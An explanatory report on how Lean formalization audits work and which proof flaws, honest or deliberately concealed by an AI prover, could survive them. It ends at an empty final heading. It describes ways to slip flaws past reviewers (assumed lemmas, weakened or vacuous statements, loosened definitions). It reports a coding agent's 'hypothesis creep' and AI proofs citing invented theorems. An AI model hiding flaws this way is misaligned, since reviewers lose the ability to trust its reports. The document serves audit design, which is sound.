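# Whether formalization audits would catch flaws an AI system deliberately concealed

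## What does a formalization audit check?

A formalization audit checks a mathematical proof partly by computer. Mathematicians normally write informal proofs, in prose and symbols, which leave out steps an expert can fill in and rely on referees to notice mistakes. Formalizing a proof means translating it and the statement it proves into a language strict enough for a program to check each step. The audit also includes a review of what the program cannot check, mainly whether the formal version means what the mathematician claimed.

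The idea is older than modern AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and were still only 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, a Spanish explainer. Hales responded with a project, run from 2003 to 2014, to check the whole proof by machine.

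Most AI-written formal proofs now use Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, and review each other's additions to it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that no human can digest that much code. Confidence in the result therefore depends on the audit.

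### One theorem, from prose to kernel

The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even has a one-line informal proof. If a is twice some number w1 and b is twice some number w2, then a + b is twice w1 + w2.

Lean has no notion of "even" until someone defines it. The tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, from Lean's own documentation, does so like this:

`def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = 2 * b`

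Under this definition, a natural number a is even if a equals 2 times b for some b. Lean passes the definition to its kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects everything a user submits. The kernel checks that the name is new and that each symbol has a type (number, function, proposition and so on) that fits its place. It does not check that the definition captures evenness, so it would also have accepted the line if the author had typed 3 instead of 2.

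Next comes the statement:

`theorem even_plus_even (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b)`

The brackets contain two hypotheses, that a is even and that b is even, and the conclusion follows the last colon. Here the kernel confirms only that the line expresses a proposition, which could be true or false.

The proof extracts w1 from the first hypothesis and w2 from the second, gives w1 + w2 as the number whose double is a + b, and establishes the remaining equation by rewriting. A person or a model usually writes such a proof with tactics, short commands that tell Lean how to build the argument. Lean runs them and produces a proof term, a single expression in the kernel's minimal language, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains with a similar small example. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof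 by working out which proposition the term proves and comparing it with the one in the statement. If the proof gave w1 + w2 + 1 instead of w1 + w2, the remaining equation would be false and the tactics would fail, regardless of any comments in the file.

The tutorial's shorter version of the proof never mentions the number 2, so it would work unchanged with the definition that has the 3 in it. Lean would then accept a theorem called `even_plus_even` that is about multiples of three. Every step would be valid, and the error would be in what a reader takes the theorem to mean. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) makes the general point that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements."

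Honest translators also have to choose how to state a claim formally. In an introduction to Lean, ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, proves the same English sentence for integers instead of natural numbers, and uses Mathlib's definition, under which a number is even when it equals r + r for some r. It is easy to see that the two definitions agree wherever both apply, but seeing this for the definitions in a research paper may take days.

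### Axioms, placeholders and trust

The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever or whatever wrote it, even a model that is trying to deceive. Tactics, search programs and language models only propose terms. A bug in any of them can waste time, but the result still has to pass the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on this design, which is known as the de Bruijn criterion. He says that to believe a proof, one can ignore bugs in the search and rely on the small program that checks its output. The kernel is also small enough that outsiders have written independent checkers. These re-check an exported copy of the proof, which guards against a bug in any one checker.

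An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another (choice) produces an element from any nonempty collection, and the third concerns quotients, in which mathematicians treat related objects as identical. Users can add more, and the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual shows how a user who adds a false one can then prove that 2 = 5. The kernel accepts that proof because it follows from the axiom.

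The same mechanism handles unfinished work. A user who has a statement but no proof yet can write `sorry` in place of the proof, as ZIB's introduction does at first with its theorem about even numbers. This placeholder is an axiom that proves anything. Lean warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but according to its reference manual, the editor's double check mark still appears when the `sorry` is in an earlier result the theorem depends on. Auditors therefore run `#print axioms`, which traces every dependency and lists the axioms it finds, and check that there are none beyond the three standard ones. Large projects automate this check. The Lean library in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which concerns a landmark result in quantum complexity theory, contains 68 assertions that selected results use only standard axioms and 228 that they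 contain no unproven step.

### The proposition, the theorem and the achievement

A clean axiom list and an accepting kernel show that one formal proposition has a proof. Announcements usually claim more than that. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, which covers ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the proposition encoded in Lean, the theorem stated in the manuscript, and the achievement advertised. They organized and contributed to the reviews they summarize, so their verdict on the ten proofs is not independent, but the distinction does not depend on that verdict.

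A formal statement or definition that does not mean what the informal one means is usually called a misformalization. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists ways the encoded proposition can fail to match the published theorem: the Lean version may define a term differently from the paper, leave out an assumption, or set conditions that nothing can satisfy. In the last case the statement is vacuous. For example, the kernel would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is prime. Lean cannot detect misformalization because the published theorem is in English, so a person or an AI agent has to read both versions.

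A reviewer needs to read only the final statement and its statement dependencies, the definitions that fix its meaning, and can skip lemmas that serve only to prove it. For Carleson's theorem, a deep result about Fourier series, *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts this material in one file of 170 lines on top of Mathlib, less than a hundredth of the project. A tool called Comparator then confirms that the project proves exactly what the file states. Reading only this material is enough only if the reviewer follows every definition down to Lean's primitives. In the MIP* = RE project, the team and one author of the original paper did this, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses.

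Confirming that a formal theorem matches the published one does not check the published argument. All ten of OpenAI's principal results have Lean proofs with no placeholders, but one specialist who reviewed the manuscript's eighth chapter asked for major revision because the analytic passages were too compressed to verify independently. The Lean proof supports the theorem if the formal statement is faithful, but a reader of the chapter may still be unable to tell whether the prose proof works.

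A flawless formal proof can still come with inflated claims about its achievement, because the kernel does not check originality or importance. Three assessments of the fifth chapter accept its lower bounds but dispute the credit, since parts of the method were already established tools. After Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a long-running human effort to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

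### Two kinds of audit

People use the phrase "checked in Lean" for two quite different exercises.

In one kind of audit, an outsider formalizes somebody's informal proof to check whether it is right. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had finished a proof that he did not entirely trust, calling it "some very convoluted thing with many moving parts" in Quanta Magazine (2021). He wrote it down in November 2019 and a year later asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it. Johan Commelin led the team that did the work. According to slides from Lean (2026), they confirmed the proof "with only minor corrections" and without fully understanding it. In this kind of audit, the outsiders write the formal statement, the definitions and the formal proof, while the author supplies the prose. If a step is mistaken, the outsiders get stuck on it and have every reason to ask why.

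In the other exercise, the prover supplies the formal proof and outsiders review it. The leading example is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Eight days before its release, Buzzard published four questions to ask of any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four satisfactorily within a day of the release. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported file, which several independent checkers accepted. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes.

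The first question was easy to answer because Alpöge had not written the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had already added it to Mathlib, along with the definition of the zeta function. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it, according to the communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. In other cases, the work of writing and vetting the statement is divided differently.

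| Result | Informal proof | Formal statement | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholze's theorem | Scholze | Commelin's team | Commelin's team |
| Riemann hypothesis | none at release, only a four-page note | Mathlib contributors, earlier | Alpöge and Claude |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Andrew Wiles (1995) | Anthropic staff, in one line | Claude agents |
| Theorem behind MIP* = RE | authors of the original paper | AI agents | AI agents |
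| OpenAI's ten results | OpenAI's model, with manuscripts by humans and the model | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model |

The last column matters least for trust, because the kernel checks that part no matter who wrote it. Trust depends mainly on whether the party that wants the proof to pass also wrote the formal statement and the definitions under it. For the Riemann hypothesis, that party did not write them. For OpenAI's ten results, one model produced the arguments and later formalized them, so reviewers must do all the work of comparing the formal version with the original. Buzzard (2025) wrote on the Lean community's forum that he had "always pushed back" against letting AI formalize definitions.

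The two formalizations also checked different things. Commelin's team checked Scholze's argument, while the Fermat run, in which Anthropic's agents worked largely on their own for 11 days, established the theorem. The run is weaker evidence about whether Wiles's 129-page proof is correct, because agents that found a mistake in it could have proved the result another way. Checking a particular informal proof for errors therefore requires a record of where the formalization departed from the text, which a finished Lean file does not have to include.

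### When only part of a proof is formal

Many audits check only part of a claim, and Scholze's challenge shows how misleading a partial success can be. His text reduced the theorem, in under ten lines, to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects, and the proof of that statement took about eight pages. Buzzard recalls that the community formalized the eight pages in six months and then needed over a year for the ten lines. After six months, the kernel had accepted the difficult core of the proof, but the theorem Scholze cared about still depended on an unchecked passage that looked trivial.

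Some missing parts are easier to spot than others. A placeholder or an extra axiom appears in the axiom list. An unproved result can also enter as a hypothesis of the final theorem, which then says "if this lemma holds, so does the conclusion". The axiom list doesn't show this, so only someone who reads the theorem statement will notice. A passage that nobody translated doesn't appear in the Lean files at all. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool for tracking such gaps, which matches a paper's theorems to Lean statements and uses a language model to label how closely each pair agrees.

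Some systems formalize only single steps. *FaithSieve* (2026) treats success at this as strong evidence only if the Lean statement targets the same inference as the prose and expresses it faithfully. A model might instead prove a similar but easier statement and leave the doubtful inference unchecked. An author concealing a flaw would also have some influence over which steps are left unformalized, whereas with an honest author those are the steps the team lacked the time or library support to reach.

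### What the record leaves open

Formalization earned its reputation in cases like Scholze's, where everyone involved wanted the truth and nobody had put the errors where reviewers would miss them. The same is true of mistakes in reviewing. One reviewer of OpenAI's sixth chapter reported what looked like a real error, until someone checked the typeset manuscript and found that software had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning a probability of failure into a probability of success. Accidental errors like these can occur anywhere, including places where auditors look hard.

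A concealed flaw is one that its author knows about and places or words so that reviewers will miss it. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain bugs, from malicious ones meant to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that a correct checker offers no protection against material that is logically sound and "designed to fool a human operator." An audit's detection rate, the share of flaws of a given kind that it finds, could therefore be high for the errors on record and much lower for flaws that an AI system chose to hide. People who rely on AI-written proofs need to know the rate for hidden flaws, but almost all the evidence so far comes from the errors on record.

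## Where do honest errors turn up?

Honest mistakes in the informal proofs that AI systems write are mostly at the hard steps, which a program that checks every step is bound to reach. People who trust formalization often assume that this is true of honest mistakes in general, but the ones that remain in finished formalizations are in statements and definitions. Many of them concern trivial cases, such as what happens when a number is zero.

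### Informal proofs by AI systems

The most detailed evidence comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions exist but have not appeared in print or online. In the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten problems and collected 39 solutions. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seventeen passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19.

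The referees complained repeatedly that solutions worked through routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. One rejected solution had to show that a randomly perturbed heat equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. It correctly identified one property as the "key point", but justified it with a published result that gives the property only almost everywhere, while the argument needs it everywhere. The editors say a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. Another solution quoted a theorem that matched the problem almost exactly and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Referees flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least 12 of the 39 solutions.

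Formalization handles errors like these well, since an unproved citation would have to appear as an axiom or a hypothesis.

At least five of the 22 solutions that did not pass went wrong in what they set out to show, rather than at a hard step. Two argued for a false statement, one proved a weaker theorem than the one posed, one relied on an invented definition, and one did not answer the question. The kernel would reject a proof of a false statement, but it would accept a proof of the weaker theorem and might well accept one about the invented definition.

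Two other studies sort errors by type. *IMProofBench* (2025) tests research-level proof writing, and the mathematicians who wrote its questions also classified the mistakes. Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common. They appeared in 40% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, the model that made them most often. All other kinds of error stayed well below 20%. The categories don't show where in a proof a mistake occurred, so they neither confirm nor contradict the pattern that the First Proof referees saw.

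In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in proofs by one of Anthropic's Opus models. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and mistaken a harmless omission for a missing case. The judge flagged 18 of the 29 when it first classified the proofs. The other 11 were in proofs it had first classed as valid but different from the human ones, and were found in a second check for geometric consistency. When the model tried again, it proved all 26 results correctly, so the theorems were true and an honest prover could repair the mistakes.

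The largest sample comes from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 run of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of those, and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

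The other 50 were valid proofs of a different statement, often a trivial one. Usually a technical term had two legitimate meanings, and Aletheia, which had not been given the database's conventions, chose the wrong one. In other cases the database or Erdős's own papers had left out a condition. Problem 75 accurately copied a statement that Erdős himself had written incorrectly. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification cannot help with such errors, since the logic was already sound.

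So about four in five of the answers with correct logic failed on the meaning of the statement. The share would probably be lower for a random set of problems, because misread problems are often easier and an agent is more likely to solve them. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, likewise says that misformalized conjectures in its collection are likely to be easier to resolve than correctly formalized ones.

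### Theorems in a leading journal

Human mathematicians also publish incorrect statements, even in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 of the journal's papers into Lean, without the proofs. In seven of those papers, the printed theorem was false because an assumption was missing.

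The slips were nearly all trivial. One theorem gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ, but omits the condition that ℓ must be at least 2. When ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the theorem would imply that a positive quantity is at most zero. Another theorem, about a class of polynomials, fails for polynomials in no variables. An expert would supply the missing condition without noticing, and presumably the journal's referees did too.

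None of this suggests that the papers are unsound. Scholze's proof also needed only minor corrections when Commelin's team formalized all of it. But the seven slips are in the easiest cases of the theorems, where neither authors nor readers had any reason to look. A reviewer who assumed that honest errors occur at hard steps would have checked the wrong part of all seven papers.

### Statements and definitions in Lean

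The *Annals* project also measured how often careful people mistranslate a statement. The team rated all 207 papers the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026 on a scale from 1 to 5, by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. It then formalized 36 of the 40 papers at the easiest level, 11 of the 37 at the second, three of the 56 at the third, and none of the rest. The team worked by hand for ten months. Mathematicians with experience of Lean then manually reviewed the results for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and departures from the paper.

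After that, the team ran AI audits on every file, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors in the statement and the definitions it depends on, and suggested testing special cases. The models found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers, the missing assumptions described above for seven, and mistakes in the team's own formalization for the remaining 11.

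That is 22% of the files, after expert review, in a project that explicitly aimed for trustworthy statements. The team fixed all the mistakes before release, and nobody has found another since, even though outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems by October 2026. The sample leans heavily towards theorems that are easy to state. A theorem that needs several new definitions leaves more room for mistakes, so the share may be higher for harder papers.

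FormalConjectures, a much larger collection, is a public repository of open and solved problems stated in Lean, started at Google DeepMind. Experts in Lean and in the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but Browning and colleagues still count 511 merged fixes of misformalizations against 3,604 statements as of 2 October 2026. The repository's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), sorts 291 fixed cases by cause.

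| Cause | Cases | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 | The translator drops a hypothesis or uses the wrong quantifier |
| Semantic | 103 | The translator overlooks how Lean represents an object, for example that its natural numbers include 0 |
| Implicit convention | 23 | The source leaves a condition unsaid, such as "for sufficiently large N" |
| Reporting | 15 | The problem changed as one publication copied it from another |
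| Syntactic | 9 | Misplaced brackets change the meaning |
| Mathematical | 1 | The source itself is wrong |

Of the 291 cases, 252 were misrepresentation, semantic or syntactic errors, which came from translation alone. In one semantic error, the definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so any theorem about such polynomials would have been vacuous. The fix restricted the condition to coefficients up to the degree.

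Mistakes in the sources are rarer, and formalization is good at exposing them. Erdős Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are free of a certain power. Repeated attempts to write it in Lean showed that the question needed several extra conditions, and the Erdős database now includes them.

### Benchmarks for theorem provers

Developers measure AI provers on benchmarks, sets of formal statements that a model tries to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five of the most widely used Lean benchmarks with checkers, programs that search each statement for known hazards. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and it defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers. For each division, a checker tries to prove that the divisor cannot be zero and reports a finding if the proof attempt fails.

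The checkers produced 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems. Most are only warnings. The largest group, 1,518 of them, concerns possible division by zero, though many of these statements may rule out zero in a way the checker could not recognize. On the ProverBench benchmark, a second pass with a language model removed 35% of the findings without losing any that the authors had confirmed.

For 398 findings the checkers also produced a certificate, a proof that the statement is false, vacuous or otherwise broken. Even this firmer number needs careful reading. ProverBench supplied 208 of the 398, and 199 of those arise because the file enters a statement as an axiom, which a prover could then simply cite. The total also covers 13 released versions of the five benchmarks. Seven of these are versions of the same set of olympiad problems, and two of those seven contain identical statements.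 Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the counts as error rates for this reason.

The team hand-corrected 20 problems with certified faults and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After correction, one solved three and the other solved two. Such faults make a prover look worse, and nobody can complete a formalization that has one in its main theorem. A missing requirement has the opposite effect, because it leaves a weaker statement that is easier to prove.

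In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu show that a kernel check reveals little about either problem. They re-checked all 635 proofs that two AI provers had released for the olympiad benchmark. Every proof passed, with no placeholders and no axioms beyond a permitted set that includes trust in Lean's compiler. An automated comparison of the formal statements with the English problems then rated 15.2% of one prover's test items as misaligned. The comparison is rough because it relies on a language model's measure of similarity, but the figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotation.

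Specialists can disagree even about a well-known case. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the misformalization until the trivial proof appeared. *Formal Conjectures* gives a milder account, in which the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis but Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. Whether this counts as a formalization error that mattered depends on whether one compares the proof with the Lean file's source or with Erdős's presumed intention.

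### The reviews of OpenAI's ten results

By contrast, the human audit of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 found almost no errors. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on individual chapters and conclude that no confirmed substantive error in a principal result remains.

Their strict definition of a confirmed error requires an established false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a reproducible counterexample. A necessary step that the manuscript doesn't justify well enough counts as an unresolved gap, and a step the reviewer didn't check deeply enough counts as incomplete verification. The request for major revision of the eighth chapter therefore doesn't count as a confirmed error. A second report on that chapter asks only for minor revision.

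Coverage is also uneven. Three chapters have one report, six have two and one has three, and the 18 reports do not represent 18 independent reviewers. Some reports examine one point closely and the rest lightly. A reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, about 0.604, and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates that lead to it. A reviewer of the tenth chapter asked to see the steps of a calculation that the manuscript calls "direct".

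The most serious objection, to the sixth chapter, arose because file conversion had dropped a bar from a formula. The objection was correct for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. The reviewers withdrew the objection when they saw the typeset page. A tally made a few weeks earlier would have listed one error among ten results, although the mistake was in the review.

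Later research supports some of the theorems independently of the reports, but it doesn't check the written arguments. One mathematician has since proved a stronger version of the seventh chapter's result, which implies the original if the definitions match. Another found a pair of groups that refutes the same conjecture as the fourth chapter, but did not produce the infinite family of examples that OpenAI claims.

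Ten results is also a small sample. If each result had an independent 26% chance of containing an error, and the reviewers were certain to find any error present, they would still find none about one time in 20. Real reviewers miss some errors, so finding none is compatible with an even higher error rate. Because all ten results already had Lean proofs, the reviewers were mostly looking at what the kernel does not check.

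### What the counts estimate

An error enters the record only if somebody looks for it and finds it. Suppose a set of proofs contains 100 errors at hard steps and 100 in definitions, and reviewers find 90% of the errors at hard steps but only 30% of those in definitions. The record will contain 90 errors at hard steps and 30 in definitions, and a reader will conclude that hard steps cause three quarters of all mistakes. These numbers are invented, but every record in this section is affected by some similar difference in which errors people look for and find.

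Automated provers do much of the filtering in FormalConjectures. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements, and people inspect the results, most of which turn out to come from misformalizations. This finds errors efficiently when they make a statement easy to prove or refute, but it usually misses errors that leave a statement plausible and about as hard as before. Likewise, the benchmark checkers find the arithmetic hazards they are programmed to detect, but they cannot determine whether a statement means the same thing as the English problem.

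Researchers add their own filters when they choose what to study. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test set from the First Proof referee reports and, on the advice of the First Proof organizers, left out one of the four systems because each of its proofs contained so many errors. Of the remaining 16 proofs, 13 are flawed, and the referees identified 24 errors in them. Those 13 probably contain more errors than that, because referees have little reason to keep listing mistakes once they have found a fatal one.

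The number of fixes per statement is also different from the error rate. Dividing 511 fixes by 3,604 statements gives about 14 per 100, but the fixes accumulated over the life of the repository, while the statements are those present on one day. One statement may need two fixes, one corrected definition may repair many statements, and unnoticed errors don't count. The figures in the repository's own paper, 291 fixed cases and 7,559 statements (including thousands of small tests), give about 4 per 100. The ratio also rises when maintainers search harder for errors, even though their fixes improve the collection.

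Audits that examine every item in a fixed set come closer to measuring an error rate. The *Annals* figure of 11 in 50 comes from one such audit. In another, conducted after release, the FormalConjectures maintainers checked all 100 statements in a frozen test set of solved problems and supporting statements, and found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. They call this a lower bound. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning and were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

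An auditor of finished proofs would not encounter the four impossible statements, because nobody could have completed a proof of them. That leaves ten unfaithful statements among 96, three of which made the prover's task easier. These numbers estimate how often an honest and fairly careful community ends up with a provable statement that does not say what it should. They are much less informative about a prover trying to get a false claim accepted. Honest translators do not favor mistakes that help the prover, and most of the mistakes in this set did not help it. A dishonest prover would use only mistakes that make its task easier, and this audit found just three of those.

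## Which flaws can survive a completed formalization?

If the checking software works correctly, a flaw can survive a completed formalization only in the parts that the kernel does not check: the meaning of the theorem, the facts it assumes, and the prose around it. A dishonest author cannot hide a flaw in the proof itself.

### False lemmas inside a checked proof

Referees of an informal proof read some passages closely and skim others, so an author who can guess which passages they will skim can hide a false step there. The kernel accepts a lemma only after checking a complete proof of it, which may use only axioms, definitions and results that the kernel has already accepted. Every lemma therefore follows from the axioms, as does the main theorem. This holds even for a lemma that nobody ever reads in a library of 17 million lines.

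Suppose a checker accepted a false lemma, and somebody later proved the lemma's negation in Lean. Together, the two proofs would give a proof of `False`, Lean's term for a contradiction. *Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, explains that a correct checker restricted to the three standard axioms should never accept a proof of `False`. So once such a checker has accepted a lemma, it should never accept a proof of the lemma's negation. This depends on Lean's logic being consistent, which mathematicians have little reason to doubt.

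*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes a ten-day project in which AI agents, supervised by Ilin, formalized a theorem about charged plasma at equilibrium. The agents made 220 submissions to the prover Aristotle, which proved 111 of the lemmas and disproved 28. Some of the 28 lacked a technical hypothesis, and others included a decay rate that is false for the electrical force between the particles. None of the 28 could enter the finished proof as a proved lemma, however plausible it looked.

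### Lemmas that the author assumes

The kernel does not check a lemma the author assumes. If the assumption is an axiom or a `sorry`, it appears in the axiom list. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit of 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, that rejected 19 because they relied on a placeholder. Such cases are easy to find, but only if somebody looks at the list. The tool in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* searches only for placeholders, so it would count a proof as complete even if it rested on an axiom invented for the project.

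An assumption is harder to spot when it is a hypothesis of the theorem. In one form of this, which Ilin calls "hypothesis creep", the coding agent, Claude Code, tended to add difficult lemmas to the main theorem as hypotheses instead of proving them. By the fourth day the theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which should have been lemmas. The code still compiled, and the number of placeholders stayed low. Ilin points out that, in the extreme case, one could prove any theorem by assuming its conclusion.

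Ilin told the agent to leave a visible `sorry` rather than add a hypothesis, and the final statement has 12 hypotheses, each with a physical meaning. Earlier, the project had replaced 15 separate hypotheses with one structure, a Lean object that bundles several conditions under a single name. The theorem looked simpler but assumed just as much until the agents proved that the physical system meets those conditions. A reviewer who counts hypotheses therefore also has to check the conditions inside every structure.

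An assumed lemma is not always a flaw. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) reports a similar project on an equation for the average behavior of very many interacting particles. One corollary shows that the particles' behavior approaches what the equation describes as their number grows. The Lean version of this corollary assumes a stability estimate. The project proves the estimate as a separate theorem, but the explanation of why that theorem satisfies the assumption, with one constant for any number of particles, is in the paper and not in Lean. Readers have to check this short argument themselves.

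### Statements that cover less than the claim

A prover that cannot prove a theorem may still be able to prove a version with an extra condition or a weaker conclusion. The kernel accepts the result because this weaker version is true.

Honest authors sometimes formalize a narrower theorem to save time. *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean* (2026), which is about how electric waves in a plasma die out, lists five shortcomings of its formal theorem. The most important is that the plasma's background distribution of particles must be small. The paper describes the other four as corners cut to finish faster. For example, the initial data must fall off faster than any power of the velocity, and the theorem runs only forward in time. All five are visible in the Lean statement, but a reader without the list would have to know the subject well enough to recognize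 each as a restriction.

A change in word order can have the same effect. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* gives an example from an unfinished formalization of a theorem about sets of whole numbers with no three evenly spaced members. The theorem has an absolute constant c, meaning that one value works for every set. The Lean statement introduces c after the set A and the size N, so c may differ for each A and N.

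A simpler claim shows why this matters. Suppose a set A contains at least one but not all of the numbers from 1 to N, and consider the claim that its size |A| is at most N·e⁻ᶜ for some positive c. The claim is trivially true if c may depend on A and N, since c = log(N/|A|) works. But it is false if a single c has to work for every A and N, because a set with N − 1 members violates it once N is large enough. The two versions contain the same symbols and differ only in where "there is a c" appears.

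*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which mismatches are common. Its 197 formal statements and definitions come from 18 Lean projects and include many pairs from before and after a change. An AI model labeled them, with a human annotator deciding uncertain cases, and 110 turned out not to match their informal versions. In 48 of these, the formal version had the wrong domain or premises. In 30 it had a wrong formula or quantity, and in 26 a required property or conclusion was missing, added or replaced. These categories overlap and are provisional. The candidates came largely from the projects' own records, so the counts mostly reflect mistakes somebody had already noticed.

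### Definitions that lack a requirement

A formal theorem can match the paper word for word and still mean something else if a definition it uses omits a requirement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it.

Leaving a requirement out of a definition can make a theorem easier or harder to prove, depending on whether the definition appears in the theorem's hypotheses or its conclusion. Suppose the definition of "solution" lacks a requirement, so that more objects count as solutions. A theorem that every solution is stable becomes harder to prove because it must cover the extra objects. A theorem that a solution exists becomes easier because an object that fails the missing requirement is enough. An author who wants an easy theorem would therefore loosen the definitions in its conclusion and tighten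 those in its hypotheses. Reviewers can look for missing requirements in the former and extra requirements in the latter.

Qiu and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics. The HyperbolicObstruction manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but the Lean formalization omits the dimension requirement. Such an omission weakens a theorem that says a complex exists, but strengthens one that covers every complex.

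OpenAI's documentation for the formalization discloses the omission, but the kernel would have accepted the same files without the documentation. A reviewer would then have had to notice that a condition was missing, which is usually harder than noticing that one is wrong.

Comparing definitions one at a time can also produce false alarms. In Miller's project, the Lean definition of a solution omits several requirements from the paper's definition, including continuity in time. The theorems that need those requirements add them as explicit hypotheses. A reviewer has to read the definition and the theorem together to see that nothing is missing.

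### A test that every candidate passes

A statement is vacuous if nothing can meet its conditions, or if only trivial cases can. A definition can also become so easy to satisfy that a theorem about it has no content.

The first version of Miller's definition of a weak solution failed in this way. A weak solution of the Vlasov equation is a changing distribution of particles that satisfies an averaged form of the equation for every test function, meaning every smooth function that equals zero outside some bounded region. The Lean definition was meant to require infinitely differentiable test functions, but an earlier change in Mathlib had made the symbol it used mean "analytic", a stricter condition. An analytic function on this space that is zero outside a bounded region is zero everywhere, so the definition allowed only the zero function as a test function.

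The only analytic function that is zero outside a bounded region is therefore the zero function. With that as the only test function, the averaged equation reduced to 0 = 0. Every changing distribution then counted as a weak solution, and any theorem concluding that something was a weak solution held automatically. For example, one of the project's first results, that a finite system of particles solves the equation exactly, could be proved under the faulty definition without using any physics.

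The project compiled throughout. Miller reports that a person found the problem by reading the definition, with a check in Lean that took thirty seconds. The repair changed the symbol in 12 places.

Ilin's project contained the same misread symbol in a hypothesis about the particle distribution. The theorem was narrower than intended but not vacuous, since it applied to analytic distributions instead of all smooth ones. Neither Ilin nor the agents noticed this in ten days of work. After Ilin announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, checked only one line and found the mistake there. The corrected theorem assumes less and is therefore stronger.

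### A theorem about variables that are always zero

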